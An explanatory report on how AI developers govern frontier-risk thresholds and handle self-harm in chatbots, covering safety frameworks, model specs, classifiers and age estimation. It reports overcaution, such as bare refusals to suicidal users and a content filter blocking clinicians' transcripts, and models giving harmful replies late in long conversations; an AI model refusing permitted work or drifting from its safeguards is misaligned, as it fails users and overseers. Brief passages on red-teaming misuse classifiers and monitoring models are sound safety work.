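Anthropic's rules used to resemble OpenAI's. Under an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to have ASL-3 safeguards in place and reassess the model before deployment. When it revised the policy in October 2024, Anthropic described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

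Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It replaces the old rule with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for the company's safeguards, and Risk Reports, some of which outside reviewers examine.

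Anthropic's handling of chemical and biological weapons is an example. It has one threshold for models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds and another for the development of novel weapons, which it had revised by the time its *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August. Its Roadmap also set a goal for testing the classifiers that guard against such misuse. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method of finding ways past them that would do at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It had "moderate confidence" of achieving this by January 2027.

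Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward programmes it had run between April and September. This is a measurable improvement to a safeguard, but Anthropic's wording doesn't make any model's release depend on meeting the goal.

Anthropic's clearest recent threshold decision concerns a different domain, automated AI research. That threshold can be met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the decision through the company's filings for a sale of shares. On 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos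 5.2, in which it said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

The two statements are compatible, as Zinner points out, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. There is also a good reason to decide based on expectations, since by the time a trend shows up in the data, the research that caused it is over. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they haven't seen. METR reviewed an unredacted version of the August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and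 Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. The public version gave only "less than a factor of 2", and Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models.

Meeting the threshold did not trigger a halt. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Its plans at this level include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and testing models for alignment more systematically.

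Anthropic did slow down later that month, but voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), still considered a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued for going slowly enough to be safe. He wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, without any incident to prompt it. Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry, but because it was voluntary, Anthropic could have shortened it without breaking a rule.

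### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less than severe harm. So far these exist only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for misalignment. They have some relevance to self-harm as a precedent, because they show that a frontier framework can apply lighter procedures to harms below its usual level of severity.

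Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and reassesses later versions if they have gained enough capability to undermine the original case for release. Its "early warning evaluations" have alert thresholds set to go off before a model reaches a critical level. After an alert, Google DeepMind analyzes the model more closely and prepares a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but if the model turns out to be far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, Google DeepMind may simply move the alert threshold.

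If a Google DeepMind model reaches a critical level for misuse, staff develop safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk, supporting the assessment with a safety case. The model may be deployed externally only after "the appropriate governance function", which the company doesn't identify further, finds the risk acceptable. Deployment safeguards for misuse apply only to external release, while those for the higher AI research thresholds also cover high-risk uses inside the company. Security levels for the model's weights are recommendations, which Google DeepMind may relax if other companies protect similar models less well.

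A model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation, the domain closest to self-harm, if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts through its interactions with people. The company calls this threshold exploratory.

### How much the companies can still decide

All three procedures end in a judgement. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google DeepMind requires the risk to be reduced to an "acceptable" level, but neither defines its standard numerically. Some reliance on judgement is unavoidable, since nobody knows the probability that a given model will contribute to a biological attack. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who makes the judgement.

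OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group answers to the company's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms and may reject its recommendations or decide without it. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse management's decisions, but it is part of the same company.

The companies can also consider what their competitors have released. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind makes this comparison in its ordinary risk assessment and has no equivalent duty to announce it. It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if a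 similar one with few safeguards is already available.

The reasoning is plausible for weapons, because someone looking for help with one can go to whichever model refuses least. It would be much weaker for self-harm, because a person who confides in one chatbot isn't protected by the fact that another company's chatbot would have given a worse reply.

### What to look for in the rules on self-harm

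Despite this discretion, the frontier procedures have features that a reader can look for in a company's rules on self-harm. One is a written threshold that the company sets before it sees the results. A threshold for self-harm would probably have to describe how the released model behaves, for example by setting a maximum rate of dangerous replies to people at risk. An average score reported after testing is not a threshold unless a bad enough score has a consequence.

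The results should also go to a named body that can delay a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and chief executive fit this description for biological weapons, although the group only advises. Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function" fits less well, because nobody outside the company knows whom to hold responsible.

A safeguard is required if the company may not release the model without it. A helpline banner or a classifier for suicidal intent would count only if the company had committed to having it in place, and working to a stated standard, before launch.

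Finally, the company should publish its reason for releasing the model, including the results that count against release. OpenAI did this for Astra when it disclosed that the model was harder to monitor and explained its decision to release it anyway. The equivalent for self-harm would be a system card that reports where a model does worse than its predecessor in conversations about suicide and explains why the company judged it safe enough to release.

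## What models are told to refuse and what they are told to say

The frontier procedures lead to a decision about a whole model, while the rules on self-harm mostly concern individual replies. They cover what a model should refuse to write and what it should write instead when someone is in distress. Some apply to the people who use a model and others to the model itself.

### Rules for users and rules for models

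OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using its services to promote or facilitate suicide and self-harm. Meta's policy for Llama also prohibits this, as does xAI's policy in broader terms. A company can close the account of anyone who breaks its usage policy.

These policies make sense for someone who uses a chatbot to push another person towards suicide, but they do little for a user who is suicidal herself. If she asks for dangerous information, she has broken the policy, but closing her account would punish the person the policy is supposed to protect, possibly when she is most at risk. Meta's and xAI's policies also do not specify how the model should answer her.

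A behaviour specification can fill that gap. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The model should also convey that the person is not alone and that there are people who care and can help, and advise anyone in imminent danger to seek help immediately. Anthropic asks much the same of Claude. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app are closer to a list of prohibited outputs, including instructions for suicide and self-harm.

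The self-harm rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has the highest level of authority in the document, so neither a user nor a business can switch it off. OpenAI therefore treats self-harm as seriously as other prohibited harms when the model writes a reply. But self-harm is not among the examples in the Model Spec's opening list of red lines for every deployment, which includes helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not track it.

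### What counts as a good answer

Models should refuse requests for self-harm instructions or encouragement, and offer support. They should answer requests for information that neither encourages nor enables self-harm, such as a summary of prevention research, a recovery story or training material for helpline volunteers. Anthropic counts refusing such a benign request as a failure in its tests. A user who discloses suicidal thoughts may not be asking for anything the model should refuse.

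For self-harm disclosures, OpenAI tells the model to acknowledge the person's feelings without judgment, help them feel heard, and offer local crisis resources. The model should not diagnose, recommend a particular treatment, give unrealistic reassurance, or pretend to know what the person is going through. It should also "never change or quit the conversation".

OpenAI gives sample replies to someone who says they may end their life, and marks three as violations. One changes the subject, another offers cheerful remarks about how much there is to live for, and the third says the model is not a therapist and then gives a crisis line. The third reply's disclaimer is true and its phone number is useful, so OpenAI presumably objects because nothing in the reply responds to what the person said.

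A bare refusal has the same defect and can do harm. Someone who has finally told the truth about how they feel may take the refusal as proof that nobody wants to hear it, and stop trying. The model also can't mention a helpline or ask about a friend. If the person does try again, they may leave out the distress and ask only the question, so the model has less information. Saltz and Leibowicz's warning about abandoning someone in a crisis therefore applies to a polite refusal as well as to ending the chat.

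OpenAI has changed its training partly to avoid the choice between answering and refusing. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) describes safe completions, a method introduced with GPT-5 that teaches a model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. The model might give a general answer and leave out details that could be dangerous. This is clearly better than refusing a student's question about suicide research, but a partial answer could still be the wrong reply to someone in crisis, whose reason for asking may matter more than the literal question.

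The October 2025 rule applies when context strongly suggests a credible risk, even if the person has not mentioned suicide, so the model has to notice the reason behind a request. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user mentions a lost job and unpaid rent while asking a shopping question that would otherwise be harmless. A reply that offers sympathy and then answers the shopping question violates the rule.

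### How the written rule reaches the model

A developer has to turn its policy into training data, or put it into the text that the model receives with the conversation, because the model does not look up the policy each time someone writes to it.

The quickest way to change what a model refuses or says is through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the first message. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude.ai, its chat product, includes guidance on sensitive conversations. Anthropic publishes the text and can change it without retraining Claude.

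Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers, has a more lasting effect. For self-harm, Anthropic determines what is appropriate using human feedback on how Claude should act and data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. In-house experts advise on which behaviours to encourage. Anthropic has also begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is gathering advice from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts.

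OpenAI began with a similar arrangement. The first draft of its specification, the *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), was meant as a guide for researchers and for the data labelers who create examples for reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI was also working on ways for models to learn from the document directly. By August 2025 the company was consulting more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, including psychiatrists and paediatricians. It used detailed guides, called taxonomies of distress, to estimate how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. These taxonomies also help it teach the model and track the model's performance before and after release.

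Each step can go wrong, since experts may disagree about what a good reply is, labelers may misread the guide, and the model may learn the tone of the approved examples without learning when to use it. *SpecEval* (2025) measured the gap between specifications and behaviour by turning written rules into test cases and having language models grade the answers. Of 16 models from six companies, Anthropic's followed the rules best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84% on Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. Both models are old and the scores cover all kinds of rules, so they don't show how often a current model breaks the rule on self-harm, but they are still a reason to treat a written rule as weak evidence of what a model will do.

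### What a business can change

Many people talk to these models through another company's product, such as a bank's customer service chat or a wellness app. OpenAI's Model Spec gives every rule a level of authority, which determines how much such a company can change about the model's behavior. An instruction from a higher level overrides one from a lower level. The table shows the levels in the October 2025 version that matter most for self-harm.

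| Rule | Level | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not encourage or enable self-harm; point the person towards help | Root | Nobody outside OpenAI, and OpenAI only by revising its rules |
| Do not build a relationship that undermines the user's ties to other people | Root | Nobody outside OpenAI, and OpenAI only by revising its rules |
| Adjustments for a user's age or for a particular product | System | OpenAI |
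| Give medical information without definitive professional advice | Developer | The business |
| Be supportive and non-judgmental; never change the subject or quit | User | The business or the user, by explicit instruction |

Suppose a bank tells the model to discuss nothing but banking, and a customer writes that his debts make him want to die. The root rule overrides the bank's instruction, so the model should still respond to the danger and point him to help. But the bank could probably have the model keep this short and return to his account, because the rule against changing the subject has only user-level authority. The root rule does refer to the supportive guidance, which gives some reason to read the two together, but OpenAI does not explain how far that reference limits what a business may change.

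OpenAI is stricter with its own products. In ChatGPT, personalisation may not override any rule above the lowest level, so a user who picks a blunter personality should still get a supportive reply. OpenAI encourages businesses to follow the same principle but does not require it.

The Model Spec also has a general rule that the model should default to inaction when two root rules conflict. This is sensible when the model might otherwise delete files or send an email, but it fits self-harm badly because doing nothing is one of the worst ways to respond to someone who has just disclosed a wish to die.

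Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever a business instructs. Anthropic also sets requirements for businesses whose products offer crisis support or other mental health content, according to a clause quoted in *High-Risk Use Case Requirements*, a record kept by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas. These products must include ways to escalate a crisis, must tell users to see a licensed provider for clinical decisions, and must not encourage people to depend on them in place of care.

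These duties matter because some of Anthropic's protections are part of Claude.ai rather than the model. A business that builds its own product on Claude writes its own system prompt and cannot assume that its users will see Anthropic's helpline banner, but it still gets the protections that come from Claude's training. Anthropic runs its self-harm tests without the Claude.ai system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies, so the scores are probably a better guide for such a business than for someone using Claude.ai.

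A business can change far more with Llama because Meta publishes the model's weights. A developer can retrain the model to change any rule built into it, and can also leave Llama Guard switched off. The licence and usage policy still forbid harmful uses.

### Stricter rules for teenagers

For years OpenAI specified the same ideal behaviour for all users. It later added protections for users it knew to be under 18, and in December 2025 it wrote separate principles for them into the Model Spec. According to *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*, the company promised to prioritise teen safety "even when it may conflict with other goals". The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles.

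The principles call for extra care with suicide and self-harm, and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. A 14-year-old who asks a chatbot not to mention his self-injury again may be hiding it from the adults who could get him treatment, while an adult who asks the same thing may just want privacy.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI turned these protections into a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The teen version has stricter safeguards around self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous activities. It should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. According to the *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI also updated its Model Spec that day to clarify how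 the model should relate to teenagers.

The rules on relationships also matter for self-harm, because a teenager who thinks a chatbot loves him may have less reason to tell a parent what he has told it. OpenAI had already barred relationships that weaken a user's ties to other people, whatever the user's age, so the teen rules extend an existing principle. They are easier to apply than that principle, because checking a reply for romantic language is simpler than judging whether a relationship is harming someone.

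These safeguards depend on knowing which users are teenagers. The Indian Express' *Why ChatGPT is launching a teen version with stronger safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates age from signals such as the topics a person discusses, when they are active and how old the account is. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can leave the teen version by verifying her age, but a teenager mistaken for an adult gets the adult rules and has no reason to complain.

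Anthropic avoids the need for a teen version by requiring users of Claude.ai to be at least 18. If someone mentions being younger, classifiers flag the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. The rule is clear, but a 16-year-old who tells Claude her age and that she is having suicidal thoughts may get a caring reply and later lose her account. Having no access may be safer for her in the long run, but she could lose it while she is still suicidal.

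The journalist Mike Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the teen version amounts to an admission that OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and chooses not to for adults. He has a point about emotional dependence, since few adults would lose anything valuable if a chatbot stopped implying that it had feelings. His argument is weaker for limits on content, because adults write novels about suicide, work on crisis lines and grieve for relatives, and strict limits would get in their way more often.

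### How OpenAI's self-harm rule changed

OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language. It published the rule later and has changed the text several times.

The May 2024 draft of OpenAI's Model Spec put self-harm under a rule on information hazards, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz supported both prohibitions but wanted OpenAI to separate them, because he thought the one on catastrophic weapons had to be much harder to get around. OpenAI separated them in the February 2025 revision, and the list of rules in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* has "Do not encourage self-harm" as a separate entry. OpenAI presented that revision as a commitment to intellectual freedom without "arbitrary restrictions", while keeping guardrails against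 real harm.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, however, allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI loosened its rule before his death. According to their amended complaint, OpenAI had earlier instructed the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. They allege that in 2024 OpenAI instructed it to keep the conversation going instead, and that in 2025 OpenAI moved suicide from the list of prohibited content to situations requiring care. OpenAI has denied the allegations.

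The public record supports part of each account. OpenAI moved self-harm out of the rule it shared with weapons, and the October 2025 text places it in a chapter called "Take extra care in risky situations". But that text also forbids the model to enable self-harm, at the highest level of authority. OpenAI published it six months after Adam Raine's death, so it does not show what the rule required while he was using ChatGPT.

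The public text is also an imperfect guide to training. In May 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet used the draft in its current form, although parts came from documents it had used to train models. If its account of early 2023 is right, the supportive approach was older than the draft, and OpenAI may have been writing down an existing practice. Internal training documents would be much better evidence of this than the published versions.

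The family's objection to keeping the conversation going is harder to dismiss, because a model that never ends a conversation needs safeguards that last as long as the conversation does. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its training. Very long conversations can also exceed what the model can process. OpenAI then cuts some of the history, keeping what seems newest and most relevant, and the user may not know what is missing. OpenAI was therefore instructing its models to stay in the situations where their safeguards were least reliable, though this does not make a bare refusal the better rule.

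The October 2025 revision extended the rule to delusions, mania, and indirect signs of suicide risk. The update of 18 August 2026 mainly concerned teenagers, unsupported claims in users' questions, and the model's limits. OpenAI's summary of it lists no change to the self-harm rule.

The revision of 29 October 2026 was larger. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not address. A summary of the list of changes by the news site Infobae mentions new guidance on context, human oversight and people's ability to choose for themselves, and the removal of most detailed advice on style. It reports no change on self-harm. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command essentially the same.

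The self-harm rule therefore probably survived, though its wording may have changed, since Mowshowitz also counted many small edits. He noticed that OpenAI's explanation of what root rules are for now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. Preventing physical harm was the most natural reason for giving the self-harm rule root authority. The new explanation could therefore influence how a model interprets unclear cases, even though it doesn't repeal the rule.

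The new emphasis on people's own choices could also conflict with the rule. OpenAI wants the model to warn people about a bad decision and then generally let them make it, which would be an unacceptable way to treat a suicidal user. The same passage partly addresses this problem. In it, OpenAI also tells the model to consider how people might feel after thinking more carefully, and gives the example of an angry email that the sender would later regret.

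### A story about the user's own death

In an invented case, a woman asks a chatbot for a short story in which she has died and her sister is sorting through her letters. She uses her own name and gives no reason.

OpenAI's October 2025 text allows the model to write fiction about death unless the context "strongly suggests a credible risk". This request alone probably does not, because plenty of writers put themselves into their stories. The model could write the story without making the death look like a solution, and ask what led her to the idea. If she has written earlier that she is a burden, or wants the story to show her family happier without her, the model should put the story aside and respond to her. One of OpenAI's examples of an indirect sign of risk is a remark that everyone would be better off if the speaker were gone.

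A user might paste in her own draft and ask only for better prose. OpenAI generally lets a model edit or translate text that a user supplies, even when the model would not write it itself. But this exception overrides only the rules on restricted or sensitive content, and the self-harm rule is in a different chapter. A model that saw signs of risk in the draft should not treat the request as ordinary editing.

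Anthropic classes fiction among the messages whose purpose is unclear. Its tests of longer conversations check whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, so a good reply might include a gentle question about how she is doing. Anthropic's classifier also looks for fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm and can show the helpline banner whatever Claude writes, which gives her some protection if Claude misjudges the request. But her story never mentions how she died, so the classifier may not flag it.

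Under either company's rules, the answer depends on what text the model has access to. If she had talked about suicide in a separate chat the week before, the model might not have access to that chat and might treat the story as an ordinary writing exercise. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was researching how to carry its safeguards over from one conversation to the next.

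## How classifiers detect self-harm in conversations

Training doesn't make a model reliable in every conversation, so developers also run classifiers alongside the model. A self-harm classifier scores the user's messages, the model's replies, or both for signs of risk. The developer chooses how high the score must be to trigger an action, and what that action is.

### From a message to a score

Suppose a student using a homework app built on one of OpenAI's models types that she doesn't want to be alive any more. The app's developer can send her message to OpenAI's moderation model, a free classifier separate from the model that writes the replies. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the classifier returns an overall flag, plus a yes-or-no label and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. A higher score means more confidence that the text belongs in the category.

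Three of the categories concern self-harm, and all three also include eating disorders:

- "self-harm" is for content that promotes, encourages or depicts it;
- "self-harm/intent" is for people who say they are harming themselves or intend to;
- "self-harm/instructions" is for content that encourages someone to do it or explains how.

The split is useful because the categories call for different responses. A high intent score on a user's message is a reason to offer help, while a high instructions score on the model's reply is a reason to block it. The student's message doesn't quite fit any of the definitions, since she expresses a wish to be dead but no intention to act on it. The classifier may well flag it anyway if it learned from similar examples. The categories also don't separate suicide from non-suicidal self-injury, so a developer who wants to respond to them differently, as Saltz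 and Leibowicz recommend, needs another way to tell them apart.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports each category's accuracy as a score that combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the classifier finds). A perfect score is 1. The general self-harm category scored 0.841 and self-harm intent scored 0.826. Self-harm instructions, the category a developer would most want to use for blocking dangerous replies, scored only 0.673, the second-lowest of the 13 categories.

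OpenAI ran these tests in September 2024 on public text datasets, and they don't cover newer data or models. The measure also depends on how common harmful examples are in the test set. They are probably much more common there than in ordinary conversations, so the scores don't show what share of flags would be correct in the homework app.

OpenAI advises developers to treat a classifier's scores as signals for their own policies and not to block content automatically. One reason is that a supportive reply can trigger a flag simply because it discusses suicide, so blocking every flagged reply would block some supportive ones. Blocking may also come too late if the app displays a reply as the model writes it, because the scores arrive only once the reply is complete, and the user may have read it by then.

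### Where the cut-off goes

A classifier flags content when its score reaches a cut-off. OpenAI sets the cut-off for its own labels, and it isn't always 0.5. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user described an image flagged for violence at a score of about 0.35. *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, an answer on Microsoft's support site, points out that the scores aren't probabilities. A score of 0.35 therefore doesn't mean a 35% chance of violence.

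Developers can ignore OpenAI's labels and choose their own cut-offs for the classifier's scores. A lower cut-off finds more people at risk but also produces more false alarms. Developers also need to recheck their cut-offs from time to time, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the classifier and warns that the same score may mean something different after an upgrade.

Microsoft's content filter for Azure, the cloud service through which it offers OpenAI's models, has a single self-harm category, alongside hate, sexual content and violence. It rates content in each category as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft defines "safe" to include journalistic, scientific and medical uses of the relevant terms, and "low" to include fiction and low-intensity depictions. By default, the filter blocks medium and high content in the user's messages and the model's replies, according to Microsoft's *How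 to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. Customers can change the settings.

This scale rates how severe the text is, which can differ from how much danger the writer is in. A quiet message from someone with a plan might rate lower than a graphic scene in a novel. Blocking the user's message is also a poor response to a disclosure. Microsoft explains that when the filter blocks a request, it returns an error naming the category responsible. If the homework app ran on Azure and the filter rated the student's message as medium, the model would not answer her, and she might see only an error message unless the developer had prepared something better.

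The filter can also obstruct people whose work involves self-harm. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, asked for help on Microsoft's support site because the filter was blocking transcripts of psychiatry and clinical psychology sessions, which licensed clinicians had to document. Microsoft's definitions put medical discussion at the safe level, but a session transcript contains the patient's own words, which can look just like a message from someone in crisis. This is one customer's complaint, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

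### What Claude.ai and ChatGPT do with a flag

On Claude.ai, a flag brings up the helpline banner. Anthropic's decision to flag fiction as well as disclosures makes sense when the banner is the only result, because a novelist can ignore it and someone using a story to talk about herself may need it. It would be much harder to defend if a flag ended the conversation or blocked the story. Anthropic's post gives test scores for Claude's replies but none for the classifier, so outsiders can't tell how often the banner appears unnecessarily or fails to appear when needed.

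ChatGPT's classifiers block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and for people who haven't logged in. They can also change which model replies. OpenAI (2025) described a router that passes the sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a model better suited to them.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers had failed to block some content, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds. Lower thresholds would catch replies that scored just below the old ones. But if a dangerous reply gets a very low score because of wrongly interpreted context, a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag many harmless replies. The classifier would need better training or more of the conversation as input.

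Detecting distress also doesn't guarantee a useful response. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research showing that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to resources. This is a good reason to have a separate classifier trigger the banner, which then appears even if the model doesn't mention a helpline.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage classifier used in Ash, a chatbot Slingshot AI made specifically for mental health support. The classifier checks users' messages independently of the chatbot. The first stage quickly flags anything that might be relevant, so that it misses as little as possible. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages to remove false alarms. If it confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner and monitors the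 chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

Stamatis and colleagues tested the whole system in real use by examining 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model screened the conversations for signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury, and clinical psychologists reviewed those that this model had flagged but the classifier had not. They found three conversations in which someone mentioned self-injury and received no crisis resources, and no such cases involving suicide risk.

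The results are encouraging, but four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI. The psychologists also never saw conversations in which both the language model and the classifier had missed the signs, so Stamatis and colleagues treat their failure rate as a lower bound.

### When the signs are spread across conversations

A classifier that looks at one message at a time will miss a risk that only becomes clear from several messages together. The model can miss it too, and OpenAI had already admitted that its safeguards weaken in long chats when it reported progress in October 2025. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, which were based on real-world scenarios and chosen because the model was likely to fail in them. It didn't explain how long the conversations were. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related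 work* announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

Risk is even harder to detect when the signs are spread across separate chats, as when a woman asks for a story about her own death a week after talking about suicide in another chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a feature for such cases called safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT can use a note in a later conversation if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. With a note about the earlier chat, ChatGPT might ask the woman how she is before writing anything.

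OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says they are separate from ChatGPT's general memory. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note and how long the model should consider it. The duration is hard to choose because a note that disappeared after a day would not have helped the woman, but one that lasted for months could make ChatGPT treat her as a person in crisis long after she had recovered. OpenAI doesn't say what period it chose.

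In OpenAI's internal tests, the updates improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. Across several conversations, the improvement was 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these figures are hard to interpret. Rises from 40% to 60% and from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements, but the first would leave four times as many failures.

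OpenAI also scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because an error in a note can affect a later conversation, and the user may not know the note exists. For example, a note might record that a man was thinking about suicide when he had been asking how to help his brother. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, so the feature doesn't seem to make everyday conversations worse.

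### Estimating a user's age

OpenAI's age prediction model, introduced on consumer accounts in January 2026, is another classifier. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that ChatGPT defaults to a safer experience when OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age. Adults placed in it by mistake can verify their age with a selfie.

OpenAI has in effect chosen to misclassify more adults as minors so that it misses fewer teenagers. This is reasonable as long as adults can easily correct the mistake, though OpenAI gives no error rates for either group. The age estimate alone can't trigger an alert to a parent, because OpenAI sends safety notifications only to parents who have linked their accounts to their child's.

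Mistakes about age are more serious at Anthropic, because it closes the accounts of users it confirms are under 18. In December 2025, it was developing a classifier to detect subtle signs of a user's age. A misclassification could lead Anthropic to close an adult's account, which is a good reason for it to review a case before acting.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Self-harm risk is rare, which makes OpenAI's 0.15% estimate uncertain and can also make most of a classifier's flags wrong. At that rate, 1,500 of every million people are at risk. If a classifier finds 95% of them, it catches 1,425 and misses 75. The share of its flags that are correct then depends almost entirely on how often it wrongly flags the other 998,500 people.

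If *p* is the share of users at risk, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table gives the results for a million users. All the accuracy figures are assumptions because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published error rates for the detectors in its chat product.

| Assumed false alarm rate | People at risk flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
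|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,425 | 9,985 | About 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,425 | About 1,000 | About 59% |
| 0.01% | 1,425 | About 100 | About 93% |

A developer can't usually get from the first row to the last by raising the cut-off, because a higher cut-off also misses more people at risk. A second check, like the one in Ash, can improve the balance between false alarms and missed cases. Suppose it removes nine in ten of the false alarms in the first row but wrongly dismisses one real case in twenty. About 58% of the remaining flags would be correct, and the number of people missed would rise from 75 to about 146.

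The false alarm rates in the table are per person per week, and a classifier that checks every message has many chances to flag someone by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, someone who sent 100 messages a week would have about a 1% chance of a false alarm, assuming the errors were independent. A classifier with a very low error rate per message can therefore still have the weekly false alarm rate in the table's first row.

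The problem is smaller on a service where more people are at risk. If 4% of users were at risk, as might be the case on a mental health app, about 80% of the flags from the detector in the first row would be correct.

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the flag does. If it shows a banner, nearly 10,000 people in the example see a helpline number they didn't need. Most lose a second or two, and some may find the banner annoying or learn to ignore it. These drawbacks are small compared with the benefit of reaching 1,425 people at risk.

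An alert to a parent is very different. At 12% precision, about seven in eight alerts would wrongly tell a parent that their child might be suicidal, and even at 59%, about two in five would. A false alert would frighten the parent, and the teenager might stop confiding in anyone, including the chatbot. If the parent is violent, an alert could put the teenager in danger.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets an adult choose someone for ChatGPT to notify if they may be at risk of self-harm. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk of self-harm* reports that a small, specially trained team reviews each flagged case before any message goes out, and that OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour. The company says a notification may still not reflect exactly what someone is going through.

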